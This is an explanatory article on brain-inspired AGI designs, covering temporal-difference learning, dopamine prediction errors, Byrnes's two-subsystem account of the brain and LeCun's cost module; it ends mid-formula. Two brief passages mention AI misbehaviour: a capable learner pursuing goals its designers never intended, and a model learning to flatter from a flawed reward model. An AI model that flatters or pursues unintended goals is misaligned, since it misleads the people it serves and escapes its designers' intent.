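# Agents built like the brain, with an inborn reward system and a learned world model, as a route to AGI

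## Reward, value and world models in animals and machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well things are going, and changes its behavior to get more. Psychologists first studied this kind of learning in dogs, cats and pigeons. Engineers turned it into algorithms, and in the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that certain cells in monkeys' brains fire in a pattern much like that of a quantity in those algorithms. One proposal for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of things people can, draws on this shared vocabulary and copies a division that some researchers see in the brains of mammals and birds. In this view, old and mostly hardwired structures deep in the brain evaluate what is good or bad for the animal, while a much larger learning system, the cortex in mammals and its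 counterpart in birds, builds a general model of the world from experience. An artificial agent built this way would learn its own world model, but its designers would supply its standard of good and bad.

Researchers disagree about nearly every part of this approach. Some want to build such agents, while others expect them to be dangerous because a capable learner may pursue goals its designers never intended. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a brain-like design, while many in the field think that large language models, which learn by predicting text, can get there without one. Still others think that dividing the brain into an inborn reward system and a learned world model misrepresents how it works. Much of the disagreement depends on where animals compute reward, whether the cortex and its bird counterpart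 are general learners, and where an artificial reward function could come from.

### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent, animal or artificial, takes an action in some state. The environment moves to a new state and yields a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent adjusts how it acts, and the loop repeats. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the environment as a set of probabilities, p(s′, r | s, a), where each is the chance of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The agent usually does not know these probabilities and has to learn by trying, so it must choose between actions it knows and others that may be better or worse. The reinforcement learning entry in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of choosing a restaurant. Someone who always eats at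 the convenient place next door will never discover the better and cheaper one two blocks away, but will have some bad dinners while looking for it.

The reward function is the rule that determines the number an agent receives as reward. A programmer can write one in a single line, such as one point for winning a game. In an animal, it is whatever inborn machinery makes sugar attractive and pain aversive. Strictly speaking, the reward is a signal inside the animal rather than the food itself, and the same food produces a stronger signal when the animal is hungry than when it is full.

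Reward covers only the present moment. Value is a learned forecast of the reward still to come. The usual definition adds up expected future rewards and shrinks the later ones:

V = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away adds 0.81 to the current state's value. An empty corridor that leads to food gives no reward but has a high value. Money is likewise valuable because of what it predicts. If an agent is wrong about value, experience will correct it, but nothing in the loop corrects the reward function, because it is the standard used to make those corrections.

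### The prediction error

To check a forecast of all future reward, an agent would seem to need to wait for all of it to arrive. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, avoids the wait. At each step the agent compares its last forecast with the reward it has just received plus its new forecast:

d = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the value of the state the agent is leaving, V(next) is the value of the state it enters, and d is the reward prediction error. The agent then adds a fraction of d to V(now), and this fraction is called the learning rate.

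Suppose a light comes on, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and the trial ends. The light starts with a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On the first trial, the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the animal partly expects the juice, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. On the third, the error is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875.

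Meanwhile, the light also begins to cause an error. Because it comes on at unpredictable moments, the state before it keeps a value near 0, so the error equals the light's current value. The last row of the table shows a fourth trial, in which the juice never comes.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
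| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The same formula explains two older findings about animals. If a rat has fully learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. It follows from the formula because the light already predicts the food, so the food causes no error to learn from. The second finding is that value can pass backwards along a chain of cues. Pavlov's assistant taught a dog to salivate to a metronome, then repeatedly showed it a black square just before the metronome sounded, with no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated to the square.

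### Actors, critics and models

An agent must choose actions as well as forecast reward. In an actor–critic system, the critic learns the value function and the actor holds the policy, which maps states to actions. The critic's error, d, trains both. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that leads to a positive d and less likely to repeat one that leads to a negative d. This helps most when consequences come late. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not hit the dead end until many steps later, when it can't tell which turn was wrong. Once the critic has learned the maze, d becomes negative at the wrong turn itself, because the forecast drops there.

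Learning of this sort is model-free. The agent stores a value for each situation but no record of the reasons for it. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and it chooses by simulating several courses of action and comparing their predicted rewards. The two kinds of agent behave differently when something changes. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and made some of them ill with lithium chloride. When the lever was returned, no longer delivering pellets, those rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never made them sick. They could have combined their knowledge that pressing brings pellets with their new distaste for pellets. A stored value for pressing would not explain the result, because it could not have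 changed while the lever was gone. In a follow-up, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses showed this flexibility, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing out of habit.

According to OECS, habit and deliberate choice correspond poorly to model-free and model-based learning. OECS also attributes some of what looks like reinforcement learning to working memory and the recall of single episodes.

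A world model can be trained without reward. In self-supervised prediction, the learner predicts its next observation, compares the prediction with what it then observes, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the data, because the next observation is the correct answer. Prediction errors also give the learner far more information than rewards do, since a wrong prediction of an image yields an error for every part of the image, while a reward is one number. Language models learn mostly in this way, by predicting the next fragment of a text. Rats seem to do something similar. In a 1929 experiment by Blodgett, rats wandered a maze without food and appeared to learn little, but once food was placed in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. A world model can predict that one path leads to food and another to a cat, but an agent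 also needs a reward or value function to prefer one path over the other.

### The parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded, layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, with areas that deal with vision, hearing, touch, movement, planning and other functions. Birds have no such sheet over most of the forebrain, and the corresponding tissue lies largely in clusters of cells. Anatomists call the upper part of the forebrain in any vertebrate the pallium, a term that covers both a monkey's cortex and the corresponding tissue in a crow.

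The striatum lies under the cortex and is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions. It receives signals from almost all of the cortex, and the basal ganglia send their output back to the frontal cortex. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, learns which sights and sounds predict danger or reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has nearly the same circuitry throughout. Neuroscientists now find it active in thought and social behavior as well as in movement, which they long thought was its only function.

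The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, and takes part in mating and other social behavior. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs reflexes and has its own sensory systems, including the superior colliculus, a visual center separate from the visual cortex. Mice apparently have an inborn brainstem circuit that directly triggers running away when it detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. These regions are small but intricate. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues in which the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contained a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types.

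In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes treats the hypothalamus and brainstem as the part of the brain that steers and most of the rest as the part that learns. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, roughly the pallium and striatum together, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Volume share is a crude guide to what an animal can do, though the high rank of parrots fits their reputation for intelligence.

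Dopamine neurons sit in two clusters in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, called the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. There are few of them, but each has a highly branched output fiber, which in rats makes around 500,000 contacts with other cells, mostly in the striatum. This makes them well suited to sending the same signal to many cells.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

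*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) discusses what that message might be. Schultz's laboratory had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came after the light instead of after the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, even though this was more than a second after the light and no other signal marked the time.

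This is the pattern in the table above, including the dip. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded this way. Apple and juice triggered similar bursts, but puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not. Schultz and colleagues also simulated the temporal-difference algorithm, with cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the prediction error moved from step 60 to step 10, when the earliest reliable sign of reward appeared.

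The match is close but not exact. When juice came half a second early, the neurons responded to it, as predicted. The simplest version of the algorithm also predicts a dip in firing at the usual time, but none occurred. Schultz and colleagues also listed larger gaps. Nobody knew how the brain tracks the interval between cue and reward, and the neurons conveyed little about unpleasant events. A single number for "better than expected" also leaves out what was better, so an animal guided by it alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

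Recording alone could not show that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats at the moment of a reward the rats already expected. The rats then learned about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it, as expected if the burst acts as d. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, also reports prediction errors in some neurons of the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex, and OECS describes dopamine signals as more varied than the original hypothesis allowed. The most important limit for designing artificial agents is that the 1997 model leaves open which part of the brain computes information about reward. On this account dopamine carries d, which already contains r, and the model assumes that the reward information reaches the dopamine neurons from somewhere else.

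### Doya's division by learning method

If the basal ganglia learn from reward, other parts of the brain may learn by other rules. In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, Doya (1999) proposed classifying the three structures by how they learn rather than by task, because any real task, such as reaching for a cup, uses all three at once. The learning methods differ in their teaching signals.

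In supervised learning, the teaching signal is a list of errors, one for each output, that shows the direction of each mistake. Doya proposed that the cerebellum learns this way. Its two input pathways converge on large neurons called Purkinje cells. Each of these cells receives about 200,000 inputs that carry information about the situation, plus a single "climbing fiber" whose firing tracks movement errors. In reinforcement learning, the signal is one number, which the basal ganglia receive as dopamine. Doya placed the critic in one compartment of the striatum and the actor in another. Unsupervised learning, which he proposed for the cortex, has no teaching signal. The learner looks for regularities in its input and finds a compact way to represent them.

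Doya's scheme is still a common starting point, but it puts the model of the environment in the cerebellum, whereas current brain-inspired designs mostly assign prediction to the cortex. In Doya's scheme, the cortex represents the current state, the cerebellum predicts what a candidate action would lead to, and the striatum evaluates the prediction. Self-supervised learning partly explains the shift to the cortex. It uses error signals, as supervised learning does, but needs no outside teacher, so a structure without a teacher could still learn to predict.

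*The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviews evidence that these two structures are linked below the cortex, whereas Doya assumed that they connect only through it. This evidence makes it harder to defend assigning one method to each structure, but it does not show that the methods themselves are wrong.

### Three meanings of "learned reward function"

People on different sides of the dispute say that a reward function can be "learned", and they mean different things by it.

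Sometimes they mean a critic. A person who comes to enjoy the sound of a coffee machine has acquired a new value, and the sound can now reinforce other habits much as coffee does. In the strict vocabulary, this is a value function. It depends on an existing reward function, and if the machine stops delivering coffee, prediction errors will gradually remove the enjoyment.

In work on language models, the phrase usually refers to a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs, a network learns to give the preferred one a higher score, and a second model then trains with those scores as its reward. The network learns from human judgments, not from rewards of its own. If it overrates flattery, the second model will learn to flatter. Only new human judgments can reveal the mistake, because the second model's prediction errors are calculated from the same scores.

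The phrase can also mean a reward function found by an outer search, in which many agents with different reward functions live and learn. The search keeps the functions whose agents did best by some further measure, varies them, and repeats. In evolution, the measure was offspring, but a programmer could choose another. Each agent is born with its reward function, even though the search found that function by trial and error. The statement that animals learn what is rewarding may therefore be true of the coffee drinker's critic but not of the taste for sugar. Evidence for a learned critic does not show that an agent could do without an inborn reward function.

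## The account of the brain as a learner steered by inborn drives

An inborn taste for sugar is easy to understand, because sugar has a fixed chemistry and the tongue has receptors for it. But people also dread debt, want their colleagues' respect and grow nervous when someone mentions a spider in the room. If these motives come from an inborn reward function, it must respond to things that did not exist when it evolved and to things a person cannot currently see or feel. Byrnes, a former physicist, has built an account of the brain around this problem, published as a series of online posts in 2022 and substantially revised in January 2026. The posts draw on a large body of neuroscience, but Byrnes presents much of the account as a personal hypothesis.

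The account divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its learning rules and wiring plan are inborn, but its outputs start out useless and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds specific inborn instructions, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and sends out the signals that train the learning subsystem. *Two subsystems* compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires. A squirrel and a human may have broadly similar learning machinery, but in Byrnes's simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status.

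### Why the genome cannot point to a concept

A cortex that learns from scratch stores its concepts without labels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes its contents as a long list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One of those patterns means "spider", but which neurons carry it depends on what the person has seen and heard. The genome contains no information about which neurons those are, so it cannot specify a connection from them to a fear circuit. For the same reason, it cannot specify connections from the neurons for "debt" or "soy sauce".

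*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics hurts because it implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. Byrnes argues that people have an inborn drive to feel liked and admired, so a circuit somewhere in the hypothalamus or brainstem must have responded to the remark. That circuit can't have a direct inborn connection to the neurons that represent Rita, grammar and politics, because those neurons acquired their meanings during the listener's lifetime. The brain could learn the connection only if something computed a signal that showed the learning algorithm when it was right. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of connecting symbols to what they stand for.

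The argument depends on the cortex starting out untrained, which is a separate empirical dispute. A reader of *The short-term predictor* (revised 2026) suggested as a compromise that the genome presets a few connections, so that some cells have a rough meaning at birth and learning refines it. Byrnes doubts that any part of the human brain works this way but says the larger account would still hold if it did. Most neurons would still acquire their meanings through learning, and instincts that must stay stable for life would still need detectors outside the learning system. A cortex full of detailed inborn modules would be a much bigger problem for the account, because the genome would then have many fixed places to connect a drive to.

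### Two sets of senses

If an instinct cannot rely on the visual cortex to recognize its trigger, the brain must detect that trigger some other way. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes sensory input twice. Visual input goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, in the brainstem. Taste input goes to both a cortical area and a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smell also appears to have a separate route to the steering subsystem.

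The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this doubling as clumsy design by evolution, but *Two subsystems* argues that an engineer would do the same on purpose, because the two systems do different jobs. The mouse's detector for a dark shape expanding overhead has to work the first time and trigger escape, so its place in the brain must be fixed. The visual cortex may well learn to recognize the same shape, but in neurons that differ from mouse to mouse. It can also learn to recognize things for which no inborn detector could exist, such as one particular tree.

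The Allen Institute's *An ancient pathway that relays visual information in the mammalian brain* (2018) also links the superior colliculus to instinct. It describes the colliculus and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, as connected regions thought to play a role in instinctive responses, such as jumping away from something scary. But the National Eye Institute's *Activity in brain system that controls eye movements* (2024) reports University of Chicago research in which the colliculus also plays an important part in sorting things into categories and making decisions. Byrnes's account can accommodate this finding, because it holds that learned information constantly flows down into the brainstem. It would be a problem for his account if the colliculus turned out to learn the categories itself.

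### How a reflex trains a predictor

An inborn detector can also provide the signal that trains a learned response. *The short-term predictor* gives the example of someone who often hears a golfer yell "Fore!" and is hit in the face by a ball half a second later. Before long, the person flinches at the shout. Byrnes attributes this to a small learning circuit with three kinds of connection. Its context lines bring in signals from around the brain, relevant or not. Its output line triggers the flinch. Its supervisor line signals, slightly later, what the output should have been. In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens the connections to the output from context lines that tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor line.

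This is supervised learning, which Doya assigned to the cerebellum. Byrnes agrees, and guesses that the cerebellum has around 300,000 such predictors, which send expected signals early to make up for slow nerves. Byrnes also extends supervised learning to the amygdala and to parts of the striatum, which Doya had assigned to reinforcement learning. Supervised learning is faster than learning from reward when a supervisor signal is available.

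With a predictor of this kind, the genome doesn't have to identify the spider neurons in advance. It can specify the supervisor and output lines because they connect to the steering subsystem, where every circuit has a fixed meaning. The context lines can come from anywhere in the cortex, and the predictor learns which ones are useful. It learns to use the spider neurons because they are active shortly before the spider reaction.

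Fear of spiders would then begin when a small, dark shape skitters across the visual field and triggers an inborn detector in the brainstem. The body tenses, and the eyes and attention turn toward the shape. A predictor in or near the amygdala receives this reaction as its supervisor signal and strengthens its inputs from whatever the cortex is representing at that moment, including the spider's appearance and the concept of a spider. If someone later says there is a spider on the person's back, the detector has nothing to respond to, but the concept is active in the cortex, so the predictor fires and triggers the same brainstem reaction.

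In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel asked how this could work when the brain never had a lesson about spoken warnings. Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, answered that the detector gets input only from the superior colliculus and a few other simple senses, while the predictor gets the whole learned world model. That model already connects the word, the sight and the idea of a spider, so a lesson about one carries over to the others.

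The shift of attention matters because the predictor learns to associate a reaction with whatever the person is thinking about. In Byrnes's example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appears. If the daydream continued, the predictor would learn to associate fear with the singer. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider and that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes regards the inborn detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, but calls the specific circuits proposed for social emotions speculative and oversimplified at best.

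### From a thought to a verdict

Byrnes's account of decisions uses the same part many times. In this account, the cortex acts as the "thought generator". A thought here is whatever the cortex is doing at the moment, such as seeing, remembering or planning. The senses and the world model limit which thoughts are possible. For example, nobody looking at an empty desk can sincerely think that a cat is sitting on it, though anyone can imagine one there.

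The current thought is sent as context to perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors called thought assessors. Each has learned to predict one steering signal. One estimates how likely a sweet taste is, another goosebumps, and another crying. Byrnes calls the full set of estimates a scorecard. A thought can be about anything, but the scorecard always has the same entries in the same places, so inborn circuits can use it without any information about the subject of the thought.

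One entry on the scorecard is a guess at the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scorecard with pain and hunger signals and input from their own senses to produce a final valence. If the final valence is strongly positive, the thought persists, controls the muscles and brings up further thoughts. If it is strongly negative, the thought ends and another takes its place. The final valence also serves as the predictor's supervisor signal, and the cortex gradually learns to produce thoughts with higher final valence.

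Usually the inborn circuits have no evidence of their own about whether a plan is good. They then pass the guess through unchanged, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. When they do have evidence, such as food in the mouth or a stubbed toe, they replace the guess with their own number, which is an override. The rule for learning is:

error = verdict a moment later − guess now

In defer mode, the verdict a moment later is the predictor's next guess, so the predictor learns to match its own later, better-informed guesses. In an override, the verdict is the number from the hardwired circuit. The rule resembles temporal-difference learning, except that the reward replaces the next guess instead of being added to it. The guess therefore comes to predict the next override rather than the sum of future rewards. Byrnes finds this closer to experience, since a stubbed toe that hurts for 40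 seconds does not seem twice as bad in memory as one that hurts for 20, but he does not think the choice matters much.

### A hungry person and a cake

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that hunger and sweetness each range from 0 to 1, and that the steering subsystem has one inborn rule for food. While something is in the mouth, the subsystem's verdict is hunger times sweetness. At all other times, the verdict is the predictor's guess. The learning rate is 0.5, and to simplify the arithmetic, the predictor learns only during meals.

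On Monday a colleague offers a slice of an unfamiliar green cake to someone whose hunger is 0.8. The thought "I am eating this cake" starts with a valence guess of 0. The first bite has a sweetness of 1, so the verdict is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The error is 0.8, and the guess rises by half of that, to 0.4. At the second bite the error is 0.4, and the guess rises to 0.6. The predictor for sweet taste also learns over these two bites, rising from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

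On Thursday the same person is at a desk, hungry again at 0.8, with no cake in sight.

| Thought | Valence guess | Sweetness in the mouth | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep filling in this spreadsheet | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 (guess passed through) | A different thought soon replaces it |
| Walk to the bakery for that green cake | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 (guess passed through) | The thought persists and the legs move |
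| Keep walking, though the bakery is closed today | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 (guess passed through) | The thought ends |
| Buy the same cake at the café opposite | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 (guess passed through) | The person crosses the street |
| I am eating the cake | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 (override) | The guess rises to 0.7 |

Until the last row, the steering subsystem adds no information about cake, only the rule by which Monday's bites counted as good. Learned estimates guide every choice after that. The world model supplies the facts about where cake is sold and what a closed bakery means. The scorecard's high entry for sweet taste could also make the mouth water during the walk. After two slices, hunger falls to 0.1, and another equally sweet bite gets a verdict of only 0.1.

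The person compared plans one at a time, which Byrnes thinks is necessary because two complex thoughts would need the same neurons to be in different states. The idea of getting the cake was active both at the desk and at the first bite, so what the predictor learned about that idea on Monday applied straight away, and the cake's value didn't have to be passed back step by step through the whole walk. Byrnes says this is why people can plan a vacation a month ahead without first taking about ten million vacations, one for each 0.3-second step in that month.

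*Social agency* (2026) disputes the original version of this example, in which Byrnes describes a plan to get a Swedish cake called prinsesstårta. It argues that the person has learned from other people to associate hunger, or thoughts of food, with ordering something, and does no planning with a world model. Either explanation could account for an ordinary visit to a bakery, but they differ more when circumstances change. The rats that pressed less for pellets they had come to dislike are some evidence for Byrnes's explanation, because they adjusted without anyone to copy. This result does not show that long human plans work the same way, and much of what people do around food is plainly custom.

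### When inborn circuits override the guess

Pain and taste are the simplest grounds for the steering subsystem to override a valence guess, but it can also use another entry on the scorecard. For example, an animal may have learned that a cue leads to a disgustingly salty taste, so its valence guess is negative. If its body is now short of salt, the steering subsystem can combine the shortage with the prediction of salt and return a positive verdict. Experiments on salt appetite in rats fit this pattern. The scorecard needs many entries because a single number for overall value would not show that salt was coming.

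The third ground is that an expected event never comes. Byrnes applies this to a story the psychiatrist David Burns tells about his fear of heights in high school. A drama teacher had Burns stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away, and after about 15 minutes it suddenly did. In Byrnes's reading, the predictors kept signaling danger because nothing in the situation had changed, until a brainstem circuit that limits how long such a demanding state can last forced the body back to calm. That override produced a large error, which taught the predictors that heights were safe. The story fits the model well, but it is one man's recollection, and other theories of learning also explain why fear fades during harmless exposure.

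Byrnes calls this two-way switch a toy model and expects the brain to blend the guess and the inborn signal in varying proportions. Each signal also has its own setting, so the brain can let through the guess about valence while overriding the one about goosebumps.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In textbook reinforcement learning, reward depends on the state of the world and the agent's action. In Byrnes's model, it also depends on what the agent is thinking. A person who hears about an unseen spider feels bad and has a reason to act, even though their surroundings haven't changed and they have done nothing. Thoughts can also be rewarding. Byrnes has proposed that the hypothalamus triggers laughter when it detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. Predictors can supply those signs from memory, so someone lying alone in bed can remember a joke, laugh and enjoy it.

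Imprinting in goslings is a simple example of a social instinct. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* explains this with a predictor reserved for "mother". During those hours, a crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like, which can include a boot or a box, and trains the predictor on how that object looks. The predictor's learning rate then drops permanently to zero. The predictor can now recognize one individual precisely, and its output connection is fixed, so an inborn rule can reward the gosling for staying close to whatever activates it. Byrnes offers this explanation as an exercise and admits to not having read the research on imprinting in depth.

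Human social drives need a further mechanism, because they depend on what other people feel. Byrnes suggests that inborn detectors for faces and voices set off a signal meaning, roughly, that the person is thinking about another human being. The concept of someone else being punched in the stomach overlaps with the concept of being punched oneself, so it weakly activates the same predictors. If the "other human" signal is on at the time, the steering subsystem can treat this activity as information about the other person's feelings and respond with sympathy, envy or spite. Byrnes believes this partly because no other way to build most social instincts comes to mind. This reason is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the rest of the model, and Byrnes acknowledges that critics could cite the difficulty of explaining social drives as a reason to reject learning from scratch.

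### Where the line between the subsystems runs

Byrnes counts the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum as learners even though they lie outside the cortex, so the division is not between the cortex and everything below it. He also counts the hippocampus, which stores memories of events. Learning from scratch is narrower than plasticity, the brain's general ability to change. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) points out that nearly every computer program has variables that change as it runs, including a video game that keeps track of a player's health. A hypothalamic circuit could likewise adjust a setting over a lifetime and still do the job it was born with. Change in the hypothalamus therefore does not refute the account, but a hypothalamic circuit that started out useless and learned its whole function from experience would count against it.

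Byrnes traces both a hunger striker's desire to eat and their desire for freedom to inborn drives, with social drives behind the wish for freedom. He also rejects the view that reason and ideals reside in the cortex and base urges in the brainstem, which would make the hunger strike a case of the cortex resisting the hypothalamus. Neither subsystem is an agent that could win such a conflict, because the steering subsystem has no understanding of the world and no plans, and the learning subsystem cannot sustain a thought unless the steering subsystem evaluates it favorably.

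Byrnes supports this with the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns its own world model. If its reward were always zero, MuZero would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. The example shows that an agent of this type needs a source of reward, but not where that source is in the brain. Byrnes also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organize parenting, social contact and aggression. This is more direct evidence, although a concern for justice is very different from parenting in rodents.

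### The triune brain objection

The idea of an old, instinctive brain beneath a newer, cleverer one resembles the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory says the brain evolved in three layers, one after another: a reptilian brain made of the brainstem and basal ganglia, then a limbic system that includes the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus, and finally the neocortex, the part of the cortex they considered the seat of human intelligence. Neuroscientists have abandoned this theory because the groupings make little sense by function or by how the brain develops in the embryo. The layers also didn't evolve one after another, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three about half a billion years ago.

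*Two subsystems* agrees that the theory is "rubbish" but admits that its own account resembles it. It argues that a learner and a steering system need not have evolved one after the other. In Byrnes's version, the first vertebrates had simple forms of both, and both have grown more elaborate since. The pairing may be older than vertebrates. Fruit flies have a learning center called the mushroom body, which may share an evolutionary origin with the cortex. Smell signals go both to the mushroom body and to a separate region called the lateral horn. Byrnes matches the mushroom body to the learning subsystem and the lateral horn to the steering subsystem, which fits the idea that each subsystem needs its own senses.

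Byrnes also groups the parts differently from MacLean, placing most of the basal ganglia in the learning system and separating the hypothalamus from the amygdala. This answers the objection about evolutionary order, but critics of layered brains might still doubt that the brain has one main boundary between learned and inborn machinery. Some of the account's supporters add to the confusion. Byrnes complains that others who tell a two-part story, including the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, still use the terms "old brain" and "new brain". Marblestone, in the interview with Patel, described the cortex as "riding on top of a lizard brain".

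The two-part division predates Byrnes, who names *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, as the closest published match. That book separates "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" domains along a similar boundary.

### Marblestone's evolved cost functions

Marblestone came to a related view by asking what the cortex is trained to do. A cost function, or loss function, is the quantity that a learning system is trained to reduce, such as its error in predicting the next word. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, Marblestone proposed that evolution had built many specialized cost functions into the brain, which train different areas of the cortex for what the animal needs to learn. Byrnes's account starts from how an inborn drive can be linked to a learned concept, while the 2016 paper starts from the variety of training signals. The two accounts are compatible,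 since each thought assessor has its own training signal.

In the 2025 essay for Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals far less. He argues that rewards for survival or having offspring would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution built intermediate rewards for things like play and exploration, which differ between species.

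The essay's clearest example of simple signals building up to complex ones is a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. In the model, an infant has an inborn detector for events in which one moving thing sets another in motion. Hands usually cause such events, so the detector supplies labels from which the infant learns to recognize hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then use hands, together with an inborn face detector, to learn where others are looking. Following people's gaze helps the infant imitate them and work out what they have in mind. None of this requires an inborn circuit with a finished concept of attention. The model shows that such a sequence can work in principle, but not that infants learn this way.

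Flies provide some evidence that a brain can use many separate training signals. According to Asterisk, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. This resembles a small bank of assessors, though Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands for humans. It does not show that anything in a fly evaluates plans.

Patel suggested in the interview that evolved cost functions could also help explain how such a small genome produces such a capable brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, and only part of it concerns the brain. Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Marblestone agreed and added that the learning system needs only a compact description because its structure repeats. Counts of cell types also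 support this account, since they show more variety in the steering regions than in the cortex. But a small genome mainly rules out storing large amounts of knowledge at birth. It would fit equally well with a brain that had a good general learning rule and only a few crude rewards, so it is not evidence that a thousand reward functions evolved. Marblestone called Byrnes's theory "very speculative" in the same interview and said it was hard to name the exact next experiment. According to the essay, testing the theory would likely take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

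## The engineering case for a fixed evaluator and a learned world model

Engineers can try a division like Byrnes's without waiting for neuroscience to settle how the brain works. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes one as a route to more capable machines. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the driving systems of the time needed vast numbers of trials and were still less reliable. The teenager can predict that a car will skid if it enters a bend too fast, so doesn't have to try it. LeCun therefore puts a learned world model at the center of the agent and adds a small hardwired module that determines what counts as bad. He calls the work a position paper and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier authors.

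### The modules and the cost formula

The perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts which states would follow from a series of actions. It has to allow for several plausible futures, because the world is only partly predictable. The actor proposes actions. The short-term memory stores states and how bad each one was. The configurator prepares the other modules for a task and splits the task into subgoals. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to find subgoals.

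The cost module evaluates states, whether the agent perceives them or only predicts them. Its output is one number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort, so a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. For a robot it might cover overheating, excessive force on a joint and a low battery, and LeCun suggests that designers could add curiosity or a liking for human company. The other part is a trainable critic, which forecasts future intrinsic cost. For a state s, the total is:

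C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

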